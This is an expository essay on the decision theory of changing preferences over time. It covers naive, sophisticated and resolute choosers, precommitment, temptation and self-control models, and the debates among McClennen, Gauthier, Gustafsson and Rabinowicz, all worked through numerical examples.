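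If the agent could take five steps instead of four, its choices would all switch. It would move on from 4, so it would stop at 3, move on from 2 and stop at 1. It could therefore move from 0 to 1 and get 2. The extra position helps even though the agent ranks it last, at −50, and never reaches it. Removing position 4 would also help, because the agent moves from 0 whenever the number of available steps is odd and stays whenever it is even.

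A sophisticated agent therefore has to know where the tree ends. Suppose it thinks there are five steps with probability p and four otherwise, and that it will learn which when it reaches position 1. The expected value of moving is then 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, so the agent moves only if p is above one half.

If the walk has no end, there is no last node to reason back from. Two plans are then consistent: stopping at every odd position and stopping at every even one. In each plan, an agent that moved from a stopping position would go on to the next one, two steps away, which is too far. An agent anywhere else gains 2 by moving one step. At position 0 the agent prefers the odd plan, which gives it 2. But at position 1 it would gain by switching to the even plan, and at position 2 by switching back. An agent free to reselect the best consistent plan at every position would walk on forever, so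 something has to hold it to its first choice.

### Successive selves as players

Peleg and Yaari (1973) treated the person at each decision date as a separate player in a game. A consistent plan is then a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, write the condition as

û(t, x) ∈ arg max J(t, x; u now, û afterwards).

Here x is the agent's state at date t, û is the proposed strategy, and J is the value of a course of action as judged at that date. The agent picks its present action u to maximise J, assuming that its later selves will follow û. The selves may disagree about which outcome is best, but under this condition no self can do better if it alone departs from û.

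In one example, a person has 12 units to consume over three periods. In each period, she values a plan by adding the logarithm of her present consumption to half the logarithm of her consumption in each later period. At first, her best plan is to consume 6, then 3, then 3. In the second period she has 6 units left, but she now gives the third period only half as much weight as the present, so she consumes 4 and leaves 2. A naive consumer doesn't expect this change. A sophisticated consumer foresees that she will consume two-thirds of her savings in the second period, but she still consumes 6 in the first. Because her utility is logarithmic, the way she later divides her savings changes her total utility by the same amount however much she saves, so it doesn't affect how much she chooses to save.

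Pollak showed that naive and sophisticated consumers always save the same amount when utility is logarithmic. This conflicts with Strotz's solution, in which a consistent planner needs to consider only how fast her discounting falls at the present moment. The weights on more distant periods matter too. In the example, she first consumes 12/(1 + ½ + ½) = 6. If she gave the third period a weight of ¼ instead, she would consume 12/(1 + ½ + ¼), or about 6.9, even with the same weight on the next period.

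Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend Pollak's result to utility functions of the form c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where a higher θ makes the consumer less willing to accept uneven consumption. Logarithmic utility corresponds to θ = 1. If tastes are dynamically inconsistent, the sophisticated consumer saves a larger share of her wealth than the naive one when θ is above 1 and a smaller share when it is below 1, except in the last two periods, when they save alike. This is true whether she favours the present or the future. She foresees that her later selves will divide the savings badly, which gives her a reason to save less, because each unit saved will do less good, and a reason to save more, because her later selves will be worse off. θ determines which reason is stronger. The result does not hold in general if she has risky labour income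 or cannot borrow.

Foresight can also do harm. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), cited by He and Zhou, found that sophisticated people may take an immediate reward too early. Suppose that someone owns a bottle of wine. Drinking it would be worth 10 this year, 16 next year, 27 in the third year and 45 in the fourth, and each year she counts later pleasures at half their value. In the third year she would drink it, since 27 is more than half of 45. Foreseeing this, she values waiting in the second year at 13.5, so she would drink it then for 16. That makes waiting in the first year worth only 8, so she drinks it at once for 10. A naive owner keeps expecting to hold out for the 45 and doesn't open the bottle until the third year. Judged from the first year, the naive owner's 27 is worth 13.5, more than the sophisticated owner's 10.

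A sophisticated agent makes the best response to its later selves, but if they give in too quickly, it can do worse than an agent with false expectations. Optimism leads the naive agent to the worst outcome in the stepping example, but it happens to keep the wine owner waiting.

### Ties and missing optima

Backward induction does not determine a choice when the agent will be indifferent at a later node. Suppose the final step of the four-step walk subtracts 2 units of value. Stopping and moving on are then both worth 0 at position 3. If the agent would stop at 3, it will move on from 2 and stop at 1, so at 0 it moves to 1 and gains 2 units. If it would go on to 4, it will stop at 2 and move on from 1, so at 0 it stays and gains nothing.

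The agent's earlier selves disagree about how the self at position 3 should break the tie between stopping and going on to 4. At position 2, the agent wants that later self to stop, because it could then move one step to 3 and stop there. At position 1, it wants the self at 3 to go on to 4, because it could then rely on stopping at 2. At position 0, it again wants the self at 3 to stop. In the usual definition of a consistent plan, a later self breaks ties in favour of the self just before it, so the self at 3 stops.

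Such a convention is enough to produce a solution in a finite tree. With a continuous range of options, there may be no best consistent plan, as Peleg and Yaari showed. Gul and Pesendorfer give a numerical version with four periods, in which the consumer counts present consumption in full and all later consumption at half. In period 1 she picks a number γ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − γ. In period 2 she consumes either 0.4 or 1. Consuming 0.4 guarantees her 1 unit in each of the last two periods. If she consumes 1, she must choose in period 3 between consuming γ at once and waiting for 1 unit in period 4.

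| Value of γ | Choice in period 3, if she faces it | Choice in period 2 | Value in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | wait for the 1 unit | consume 1 | 2 − γ |
| above 0.5, up to 0.8 | consume γ at once | consume 0.4 | 2.2 − γ |

If γ is above 0.5, she knows in period 2 that she would give in later, so she takes the guaranteed path. In period 1 she wants this to happen, but with γ as small as possible. Setting γ at 0.51 gives her a value of 1.69, and 0.501 gives 1.699. At exactly 0.5, she will wait in period 3, so in period 2 she no longer prefers the guaranteed path, and the value falls to 1.5. No choice of γ is best, because she can always do better with one that is closer to 0.5 but still above it.

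Breaking the tie at 0.5 the other way would solve this example, but Gul and Pesendorfer show that any tie-breaking rule that depends only on past consumption fails in other examples. They also prove that, for preferences that may depend on past consumption, the theory cannot cover every decision problem with more than three periods if utility is continuous and increasing and even very small stakes can produce reversals. Peleg and Yaari let behaviour depend on which decision problems the person had faced as well as on what she had consumed. This restores a solution, but behaviour then often changes abruptly when the problem changes only slightly.

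### The price of being bound

The sophisticated stepping agent stays at 0 only because it cannot rely on itself to stop at 1. Suppose it can sign a contract that forces it to stop there. Signing is then one more option at the first node, so backward induction still applies. At a price of p, signing is worth 2 − p, staying is worth 0 and moving without a contract is worth −2, so the agent will sign at any price below 2.

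How much an agent will pay for the contract depends on what it expects to do without it. With five steps available, the sophisticated agent would pay nothing because it already stops at 1. A naive agent would also pay nothing because it expects to stop at 1, even though the contract would raise its result from −28 to 2 by its own starting ranking. In other cases, the sophisticated agent may have to pay 1.90 for something that an agent with steady preferences could do for free, which raises the question of whether others can exploit it.

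By the same reasoning, the consumer with 12 units would give up as much as 0.35 of them, or about 3 per cent, to bind herself to the plan of 6, 3 and 3. With the remaining 11.65 units, she would do as well by her first ranking as she would by consuming 6, 4 and 2.

When discounting causes the reversal, the amount a person would pay to commit herself also depends on the date. In the earlier choice between 60 in ten days and 100 in twelve, the larger reward is worth about 2.2 more to her at the start, so she would pay up to that amount to bind herself to wait. The amount rises to about 2.5 on the fourth day and falls to zero on the eighth, after which she would pay to avoid being bound.

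Strotz saw signs in ordinary life that people pay to bind themselves. They bought insurance policies and joined Christmas Clubs (savings schemes for the holiday season) although the returns were low. He took his own annual salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up the interest he could have earned. He added that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it later, at least for a time, since otherwise they would have had no reason to do it.

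These examples are suggestive, but people may have other motives. Tyson considers a similar argument by the economist David Laibson, who took people's large holdings of housing, pensions and other illiquid assets as evidence that they like to constrain their own choices. Tyson sees some truth in this. But people don't buy houses merely to put their money out of reach, and employers and governments may have designed pension schemes to influence savers who never asked for a constraint.

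### Ropes, penalties and new tastes

The classic case of precommitment is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens but fears that their singing will lure him into danger, so he has his companions tie him to the mast. Strotz opens his paper with the lines in which Ulysses tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

The arrangement depends on that order. Once the stepping agent reaches position 1, moving on to position 2 would gain it 2 by its new ranking. If the other party to its contract can release it, the agent will offer that party something to do so. The contract is reliable only if the other party will refuse the offer or has no power to release it.

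The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this use of force with external incentives, which leave the unwanted option open but make it less attractive. An employee might join a retirement scheme that starts deducting contributions from her pay next month, charges for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. If no scheme is available and she hates breaking promises, she might promise a friend that she will save. The delayed start and the notice period help because she is tempted to spend only when the money is close at hand.

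A penalty has to be large enough by the agent's later ranking. At position 1, moving to 2 is worth 2, so a penalty of 1 for leaving would be too small, but anything above 2 would stop the agent. The agent could instead penalize the last step, from 3 to 4. It would then stop at 3 if it got there, and would move from 2 to 3. Anticipating this, it would stop at 1 and never reach the penalized step. This works only if its later selves also reason by backward induction. Naive later selves would continue to 3, which is worth −12 from position 0, whereas a penalty above 2 for leaving position 1 would stop even them at 1.

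A penalty also allows exceptions. Suppose that reaching position 2 has a one-in-four chance of bringing a benefit of 30, according to the rankings at both positions 0 and 1, and that the agent will learn at position 1 whether the benefit is available. The table shows the results for the four-step walk, as judged from position 0.

| Arrangement | No benefit at 2 | Benefit at 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
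| No constraint | −2 | 28 | 5.5 |
| Forced stop at 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Charge of 5 for leaving 1 | 2 | 23 | 7.25 |

Here a forced stop makes the agent worse off than no constraint. The charge works better because it keeps the agent at 1 in ordinary circumstances but lets it continue when the gain is large enough. Strotz thought that this kind of uncertainty, about both future tastes and opportunities, explained why people do not bind themselves more often. People who pay to restrict some of their choices will also pay to keep others open.

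A person can also try to change what she will later want. Strotz supposed that most people begin life with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure then teach them thrift. In some people the training changes their tastes, so they no longer have a reason to bind themselves. Others learn only to plan consistently while keeping their old tastes, and Strotz attributed their occasional binges and extravagances to moments when they follow those tastes instead of their plans.

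An extreme version of this strategy is to interfere with one's own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Derek Parfit's story in which a robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children if he refuses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, and the threats no longer work because he can't respond to them sensibly.

The stepping agent would do the same kind of thing if it could keep itself from getting used to position 1. It would arrive there with its ranking from position 0 unchanged and stop because it wanted to. Judged from position 0, this is worth 2, the same as a contract. The difference is that under the contract, the agent at position 1 wishes it could go on.

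### Temptation without a change of preference

A person may want fewer options even if her preferences never change. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. She prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but the hamburger will tempt her if it is on the menu. They give the value of a menu A as

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

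The function u ranks meals as she would if she could commit in advance, and v measures how tempting they are. At lunch she chooses the meal with the highest u + v. The formula then subtracts the v of the most tempting meal available. If she chooses x, the cost of self-control is how far v(x) falls below this maximum.

Let the vegetarian dish have u = 6 and v = 0, and the hamburger u = 2 and v = 3. A menu with only the vegetarian dish is worth 6, and a menu with only the hamburger is worth 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. If both are available, she chooses the vegetarian dish, since its u + v of 6 exceeds the hamburger's 5, but the menu is worth only 6 − 3 = 3. She eats the same meal as in the vegetarian restaurant, but she would give up as much as 3 units of utility to go there and avoid having to resist the hamburger. If the hamburger's temptation value v were 5, she would give in, since its u + v of 7 would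 exceed 6, and the menu with both meals would be worth 7 − 5 = 2.

Strotz's sophisticated consumer values a menu exactly as much as the meal she will choose from it, so she would never pay to remove a meal she was going to refuse. The combined menu must therefore be worth the same to her as one of the two single-meal menus. A value strictly between theirs, like the 3 in the example, is evidence of costly self-control.

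The two theories can still be hard to tell apart. If self-control is too difficult, the person always takes the most tempting option and behaves as Strotz's consumer does. In their 2005 paper on changing tastes, Gul and Pesendorfer prove that preferences under which self-control takes effort can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory. A person's choices therefore cannot show that her preferences have changed, at least when she always gives in.

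The theories describe the benefit of a smaller menu differently. On Strotz's account, the restriction helps the morning self but frustrates the lunchtime self. On the temptation account, the diner agrees at both times that she would be better off in the vegetarian restaurant, though once the hamburger is in front of her, eating it may be the best she can do. The stepping agent's moves fit either account because it can never go back. Once it reaches position 4, its formula ranks that position above position 0, but its choices can't show whether it prefers being there or would prefer never to have set out.

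The temptation model has a restrictive assumption of its own, called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then their combination is no better than A and no worse than B. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation Driven Preferences* that this assumption excludes some plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter doesn't know whether she will crave sweet or salty food. A menu of salad and cake tempts her only on days when she craves sweet food, and a menu of salad and crisps only on days when she craves salty food, but a menu with all three tempts her every day. She may therefore rank the largest menu below both smaller ones, which set betweenness forbids. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged such possibilities but left them out to keep their model close to standard theory.

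Past choices can enter the model by changing the strength of the temptation. In *Harmful Addiction*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) multiply v by a factor σ that increases with the amount of a drug the person took in the previous period. The function that ranks what he would choose under commitment does not depend on that amount. In the restaurant example, the hamburger's temptation value would become 3σ, and the diner would give in once σ exceeded 4/3. An addict in this model may at first resist with little effort, then with more, and finally stop resisting, while what he would commit himself to stays the same.

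In this model, a drug tax that leaves the most tempting option affordable reduces consumption but makes the person worse off, because he pays more or struggles harder to resist. A ban can help him by removing the temptation, provided he would commit to complete abstinence if he could. He may also check into a rehabilitation centre, which the model treats as a costly, temporary commitment. The paper compares this to taking naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the euphoric effects of opioids for up to three days. It predicts a cycle in which consumption rises until the person seeks treatment, with a binge just beforehand, and begins to rise again afterwards.

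### What binding leaves unsolved

On Strotz's account, binding makes behaviour follow the first plan but doesn't remove the conflict between the rankings. The stepping agent whose contract makes it stop at 1 would still prefer to go on to 2. Whether its earlier self was entitled to bind it is a further question. Hammond's complaint about the preferences also still applies, since the agent would behave differently if nobody offered it a contract.

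The agent also has to forecast the shift correctly. Suppose the stepping agent underestimates it, as in Loewenstein and colleagues' account of projection bias, and predicts its later values by averaging its present values with its true later ones. At position 0, it predicts that when it reaches 1, stopping there will seem worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 and going on to 2 will seem worth (2 − 2)/2 = 0. It therefore expects to stop at 1 and doesn't pay for a contract. At position 1 its ranking has shifted completely, so it moves on, wrongly predicting that it will stop at 2. It ends at 4, as a naive agent would, even though it predicted half of each shift.

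Gul and Pesendorfer show how an observer could detect such mistakes. If a person strictly prefers a menu without a certain option, she must expect to choose that option when it is available. The observer can then check whether she does. If her expectations are right, removing options she will not choose should not change the menu's value. The naive stepping agent fails this test. Removing the option of stopping at 1 would lower its valuation of the walk from 2 to 0, even though it never stops there when it can.

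An agent may correctly predict a later preference without knowing the reason for it. For example, a woman moving to a city for one year might expect that by the end she will want to stay. She thinks habit will be the reason, and she does not want habit to govern her life, so she signs a contract that forces her to leave. During the year she discovers that the work and the friendships there are better than she had thought possible. She now wants to stay, as she predicted, but the contract prevents her from acting on what she has learned.

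She could have made an exception for new information, but such an exception is hard to write. At the end of the year she may sincerely believe she has learned something even if she has only grown used to the place, and nobody else may be able to tell the difference. A strict contract therefore risks locking in her earlier mistakes, while a lenient one lets her out whenever her tastes change. A penalty is a compromise, but she has to set its size before she knows how strong either reason for staying will be.

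Even if its forecast is correct and it has nothing left to learn, the stepping agent has to find someone to enforce its contract and pay their fee. An agent that could stop at position 1 simply because it had planned to would keep the full payoff of 2.

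## McClennen: carrying out the plan one adopted

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this possibility in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), calling it resolute choice. A resolute agent ranks all its plans at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out, even at nodes where it would have chosen otherwise without the plan. The stepping agent therefore walks to position 1 and stops, without a contract or a fee. Hammond's addict takes the drug and gives it up while it is still harmless, which is the outcome he ranked first.

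A sophisticated agent plans around the choices it expects to make later, whereas a resolute agent adopts a plan and then chooses as the plan prescribes. In *Rethinking rational cooperation* (1998), McClennen describes his earlier book as arguing that expected-utility reasoning should be revised to account for people's ability to coordinate with their own future selves. Few would deny that people have this ability to some degree. The dispute is over whether it is rational to use it once one no longer wants what the plan prescribes.

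### Four conditions that conflict

McClennen divided Hammond's consequentialist premise into weaker conditions, so that a critic could reject one and keep the rest. Lotito sets out four main conditions. One of these, simple reduction, applies when the agent makes one choice at the start and leaves the rest to chance. It requires the agent to rank its plans exactly as it ranks the outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, that they lead to.

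The next condition is that an agent facing a given problem should find the same plans acceptable whether it commits to a whole plan with a single choice or makes each choice when it gets there. McClennen calls this normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.

The other two conditions are dynamic consistency and separability. McClennen distinguishes them by how the agent views the rest of a tree, which it can see either as the continuation of a plan it has already judged or as a new problem with no history. Dynamic consistency requires the agent's choice at a node to match its earlier judgement of the continuation, while separability requires it to match what the agent would choose if the problem were new. If the agent's preferences shift, the new problem has to include the shifted ranking. In the stepping example, the agent at position 1 should therefore be compared with one who is already used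 to that position but has made no plan.

The stepping agent cannot meet all four conditions. If it could fix its final position with a single choice at 0, simple reduction would require it to choose 1. Because the two forms must agree, walking to 1 and stopping is also the best plan when the agent takes each step separately. Dynamic consistency then requires it to stop at 1. But an agent at 1 without a plan would move on, so separability requires the stepping agent to move on too.

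| Chooser | Simple reduction | Planned and stepwise forms agree | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | keeps | keeps | gives up | keeps | 4 |
| Sophisticated | keeps | gives up | keeps | keeps | 0 |
| Resolute | keeps | keeps | keeps | gives up | 1 |

The table also shows why only the sophisticated agent will pay for a contract. It would choose 1 in the planned form of the problem but gets 0 in the stepwise form, and a contract turns the stepwise form into the planned one. The resolute agent has no reason to pay because the two forms are already equivalent for it.

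### What resoluteness gains

McClennen's case for giving up separability is pragmatic. By the ranking at position 0, only the resolute agent gets the full 2.

Thoma (2017) describes a more familiar case in *Advice for the Steady*. A woman plans to watch one episode of a television series in her coffee break. Beforehand she ranks one episode above none, and none above two, because after two she won't finish her work. Once she has seen the first, she would rather watch another. When the break is over, she returns to her original ranking. If she is sophisticated she watches nothing, even though at all three times she prefers one episode to none. Thoma points out that skipping the first episode is a way of binding oneself that requires a sacrifice. The woman gives up the first episode to avoid watching a second, which she could have avoided without giving up anything if she had been able to stop.

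McClennen developed his theory mainly for choices under risk, where a person's preferences can violate the independence axiom. In an example he took from Kahneman and Tversky, someone prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. She can enter a lottery with a 34 per cent chance of reaching a node where she chooses between the sure $2,400 and the gamble. She can also decline and take a 34 per cent chance of $2,401, with $1 otherwise. Her favourite plan is to enter and gamble, which gives her a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 overall. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would take the sure money at the node, so she declines the lottery. A resolute chooser enters it and gambles as planned.

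Foresight can even cost an agent money whatever happens. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, shows this with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each either black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will toss a coin and draw a ball. Suppose that the agent dislikes betting at unknown odds, and give the stakes in dollars:

- She can accept a bet now that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the results are heads and black or tails and yellow. The coin makes the chance of winning exactly one in three.
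- Or she can wait for the coin. After heads, she may bet $100 on red, or take $2 plus a $100 bet on black. After tails, she has the same options with yellow in place of black.

Waiting and then betting on black or yellow gives her the same chance of the $100 and one dollar more. But after the coin lands, black and yellow have unknown odds, and she would switch to red. Red also has a one-in-three chance but doesn't pay the extra dollar, so if she foresees the switch, she accepts the first bet. She then ends up a dollar poorer than if she had waited and kept to her plan, whichever ball comes out.

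This argument is strong when the agent's wants stay the same, as hers do here, since she never prefers to have a dollar less. But the stepping agent's wants change. It gains 2 by its ranking at position 0, and by its ranking at position 1 it would do better to go on. McClennen therefore needs to show that the self at position 1 also has some stake in the plan.

### Cooperation among successive selves

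McClennen answers that an agent can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The arrangement must be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for some selves and worse for none. According to Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen also uses this to explain why the later self has an incentive to comply. As Thoma reads him, resoluteness has an advantage when it leaves some self better off than sophisticated choice would, and no self worse off.

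In the stepping example, only the selves at 0 and 1 make choices under the resolute plan.

| Outcome | Value at position 0 | Value at position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0 (sophisticated choice) | 0 | −8 |
| Stop at 1 (resolute choice) | 2 | 0 |
| Go on to 2 and stop | −2 | 2 |

Stopping at 1 is the only outcome that both selves prefer to staying at 0, since the self at 0 would rather stay there than end at 2, 3 or 4. The plan therefore passes McClennen's test, and the selves have no other mutually preferred outcome to bargain over.

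However, the self at position 1 has already received its benefit by the time it has to do its part. Staying at position 0 is no longer possible, and its remaining options are worth 0 and 2, so cooperating leaves it 2 worse off. The gain of 8 is measured against staying at position 0. An agent that respects separability ignores that outcome once it is out of reach, so the gain gives it no reason to give up separability.

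McClennen's test also doesn't support some resolutions that look just as sensible. Thoma imagines knowing that at four o'clock she will want a pastry which she would now prefer to forgo. The craving will come whatever she does, and she has no way to bind herself. A sophisticated chooser would therefore eat the pastry. Because she will prefer eating it at four o'clock, resisting would make her later self worse off than sophisticated choice does, so McClennen's argument doesn't apply. It applies to the television series only because the woman could have avoided the temptation by watching nothing. Whether it applies to the addict depends on a preference that Hammond's example leaves open. If after a first dose he would rather never have started than have to stop now, the resolute plan makes his later self worse off than abstinence would.

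Thoma also doubts that an agent's earlier and later selves can cooperate as separate people do. If they are separate agents, the later self never agreed to the resolution, because it did not exist when the earlier self made it. She compares this to a farmer who takes a break and finds that his neighbour has harvested half his field, hoping for help in return. It might be kind of the farmer to help, but it would not be irrational to refuse. If the selves are stages of one agent, the agent's new preferences replace the old ones. Suppose the farmer had promised to help, but the neighbour now preferred to harvest alone. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. McClennen needs the selves to be distinct enough for the earlier preference to keep its force, yet close enough for the later self to regard the resolution as its own, and Thoma does not see how they could be both.

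### Gauthier's test and the toxin puzzle

The farmers come from David Hume, and the philosopher David Gauthier used them in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) to defend a similar view. Both farmers would do better by helping each other than by harvesting alone, but farmer A's field ripens first. Once B has helped him, A does best by not helping in return. B foresees this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone. A could get B's help by sincerely assuring B that he will return it. To be sincere, A has to expect to keep his word.

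Gauthier concluded that we should assess whole methods of deliberation by how well they serve the agent, and assess each action by whether the best method recommends it. On his method, an agent who has given an assurance or made a resolution compares how well it would have done if it had never made that commitment with how well it will do if it carries the commitment out now. It keeps the commitment unless doing so would be worse. At position 1 the stepping agent compares −8 with 0, so it stops.

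Thoma replies that the stepping agent's preferences change, while the farmers' stay the same. Farmer A can always say that the method that let him give a sincere assurance is best by his own preferences. The agent at position 1 can't say this about a method that tells it to stop, because by its present ranking the best method would take it to 2. Gauthier evaluates the outcomes by the new ranking, but compares them only with what would have happened without the resolution. The agent at 1 can ask why it should settle for beating that outcome when it could do better still.

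Gauthier later observed that people who are tempted often still want to resist similar temptations in future. The woman wants a second episode today but wants to stop at one tomorrow. Even now, she prefers always resisting to always giving in, but she would most like to give in today and resist ever after. Thoma argues that only someone who already wants to treat similar cases alike has a reason not to make an exception today.

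Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, separates the benefit of forming an intention from the benefit of acting on it. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable device will detect whether you have this intention, and if you do, the money will reach your account in the morning, before you are due to drink. You may keep it even if you change your mind. You may not use tricks such as hiring someone to force you.

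Suppose the money is worth 100 to an agent and the illness is worth −5. By the afternoon, the money is either in her account or not, and drinking only makes her ill. If she is a sophisticated chooser, she knows at midnight that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention, and she gets 0. If she is a resolute chooser, she plans to drink, receives the money and drinks, for a total of 95. Her plan also passes Gauthier's test, since 95 is better than the 0 she would have had without the intention. She would prefer 100, but she can't get it by planning at midnight to change her mind, because then she would have no intention to drink.

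You want the same things at midnight and in the afternoon, so Thoma's objection about changing standards does not apply here. Yet many people who would admire the woman for turning off the television think it absurd to drink the toxin. Kavka thought you cannot intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do. Michael Bratman, who judges by what the agent will later regret, accepts resisting many temptations but not drinking the toxin.

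These reactions may arise because the stepping agent, at position 0, wants its later self to stop at 1, whereas at midnight nobody, including you, wants you to drink the toxin. You want only to form the intention, and you can form it only if you are someone who will drink. A defender of resolute choice could limit the theory to plans whose later steps the agent wanted for their effects when adopting them. That would spare you from drinking the toxin, but it would also give up part of the pragmatic argument, since the resolute drinker ends up 95 better off.

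### Six accounts of what a resolute agent does

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) holds that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He is defending the claim that an agent with incoherent preferences will knowingly pay for something it could have kept for free, so his examples involve preferences that stay fixed. But his question about how resolute choice works applies equally to the stepping agent when it stops at position 1. He finds six answers in the literature and rejects them all.

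On the *counter-preferential* approach, the agent stops even though it still prefers to go on to 2. Gustafsson considers this plainly irrational. An agent's preferences over final outcomes should already cover everything it cares about, so if it prefers to move on all things considered, it has no reason left to stop. At position 1 the alternative to stopping is ending at 2, so it doesn't matter that stopping is better than never having set out.

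The *constraint* approach makes the agent unable to leave position 1 once it has adopted the plan. Gustafsson objects that planning to do something neither removes one's ability to do otherwise nor feels as if it does. If adopting a plan did have this effect, it would work like a free contract. The original tree contains no such contract, so the theorist would have to add it as a further option at position 0. We can then suppose that the contract costs enough for the agent to reject it and face its original problem again.

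On the *revision* approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so that it prefers to stay when it reaches 1. Gustafsson repeats that this adds an option to the tree. He also thinks that if an agent can avoid harm only by replacing its preferences, that is evidence against the preferences it started with.

The *second-order* approach keeps the agent's ranking of outcomes but adds a higher-level preference for steadfastness that overrides this ranking. Gustafsson replies that any preference that determines what the agent does belongs in its overall ranking. The *fine-grained* approach includes the preference there by distinguishing "ending at 1 as planned" from "ending at 2 in breach of the plan". If keeping to its plan is worth more than 2 units to the agent, it will stop. Gustafsson questions why the agent would care about keeping to its plan, since its reasons for adopting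 the plan no longer motivate it and having made a decision is not in itself a reason to carry it out. He regards any such concern as irrational, much like a concern for sunk costs.

Finally, under the *conservative* approach, the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help the stepping agent, which prefers to move on at 1. It would help the person who cannot compare music with medicine, and who might turn down a doctor's job only to take it later at lower pay. If she has planned to become a musician, she becomes one. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires her to follow that plan. She left the lower-paid job out of her plans only because a better-paid one was available. Now that the better-paid job is gone, he sees nothing irrational in taking the lower-paid one.

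### The resolute chooser's reply

The best reply builds on the revision approach. According to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), McClennen himself thought that committing to a plan changes how the agent evaluates its options at later nodes. A resolute agent at position 1 therefore acts against only the preference it would have had if it had arrived without a plan, not against any preference it actually has. McClennen already distinguishes these preferences through his two ways of looking at the rest of a tree.

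Rabinowicz also answers the complaint about added options. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he writes. It makes a new choice at every node and could depart from the plan at any of them. Describing an agent who makes these choices well does not add a move to the tree, so on this view there is no separate act of self-alteration at position 0 to put a price on.

Gustafsson's remark that revision counts against the original preferences is harder to answer when those preferences form a cycle. The stepping agent can accept the remark more easily, because it keeps the ranking it had at position 0 and gives up the shift. Hammond would approve of the result but not the reason for it. The agent would still move on from position 1 if it had got there without a plan, and his consistency premise rules out letting a plan change the choice made there.

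On whether an agent may care about its plans, Gustafsson acknowledges that he is placing a substantive limit on what a rational agent can prefer, which purely formal decision theory does not do. Many people care about finishing what they set out to do. Someone who walks the last mile of a planned route in the rain may be stubborn, but an appeal to sunk costs is not enough to show that she is irrational. She may also have a purely forward-looking reason to finish, since breaking this resolution would give her less reason to rely on the next one. But that reason is compatible with separability, and it disappears on the last occasion when she needs to rely on herself.

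These replies show that a resolute agent can be coherent, but not that an agent makes a mistake if it reaches position 1, finds that it is no longer committed to its plan, and moves on.

### Wise choice and limited cooperation

Rabinowicz accepts both points. He regards resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have in different degrees. It is usually stronger over short periods than long ones, training can improve it, and some of it may be innate. He thinks it is good to have but denies that rationality requires it. Whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time, including its beliefs about its own self-control. He compares the agent to a married couple who share their assets but make decisions separately. If they disagree, a series of trades that each finds reasonable can leave them both poorer. They would do well to coordinate better, but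 neither has made an irrational choice.

Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, had already proposed a policy for agents with imperfect self-control, which he calls wise choice. The agent discards any plan it predicts it wouldn't carry out after adopting it, then adopts the best of the rest. Sophisticated choice also involves predicting one's later choices, but it assumes that adopting a plan won't influence them. Wise choice drops this assumption, and with it separability as a general rule. It also drops McClennen's assumption that the planned and stepwise forms of a problem are equivalent, since the agent might not complete a plan that would be best as a single binding choice.

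A wise stepping agent will set out and get 2 if it can trust itself to stop at 1, but will stay at 0 if it knows it would give in. Suppose instead that it is unsure, and expects to keep its resolution with probability q and otherwise to go on to 2 and stop there. Setting out is then worth 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2 at position 0, so it should go if q is above one half. If a first lapse would lead it all the way to 4, setting out is worth 2q − 28(1 − q) = 30q − 28, and it should go only if q is above 14/15, or about 93 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out how often real people keep such plans.

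Wise choice takes the agent's self-control as given. Jaffray instead asks what each self could reasonably accept. He concedes that resolute choice may not be psychologically feasible, but notes that successive selves share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another. In his least demanding proposal, each self rules out any step that belongs only to dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in at least one case. The agent then solves the reduced tree by backward induction. This procedure keeps the agent from paying to return to an earlier position or to avoid information. The agent can still end up with a dominated plan, because steps from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one.

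McClennen's fuller procedure starts with a list of undominated plans and works back from the end of the decision tree. At each node, the current self rejects any continuation whose value to it falls more than a fixed amount, ε₀, below that of the best one it knows it can count on. An earlier self can then choose only among continuations that every later self has accepted. If no plan survives, the selves have failed to cooperate.

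In the stepping example, stopping is worth 0 to the self at 1, while ending at 2, which it can count on doing, is worth 2. It will therefore accept the resolute plan only if its tolerance, ε₀, is at least 2. If ε₀ is smaller, the agent stays at 0, as a sophisticated agent would. In the urn example, suppose the agent treats the unknown chance of black as if it were 25 per cent. After heads, the offer on black is worth $27 to her and a bet on red is worth about $33. She would have to give up more than $6 by her later valuation to gain one dollar by her earlier one.

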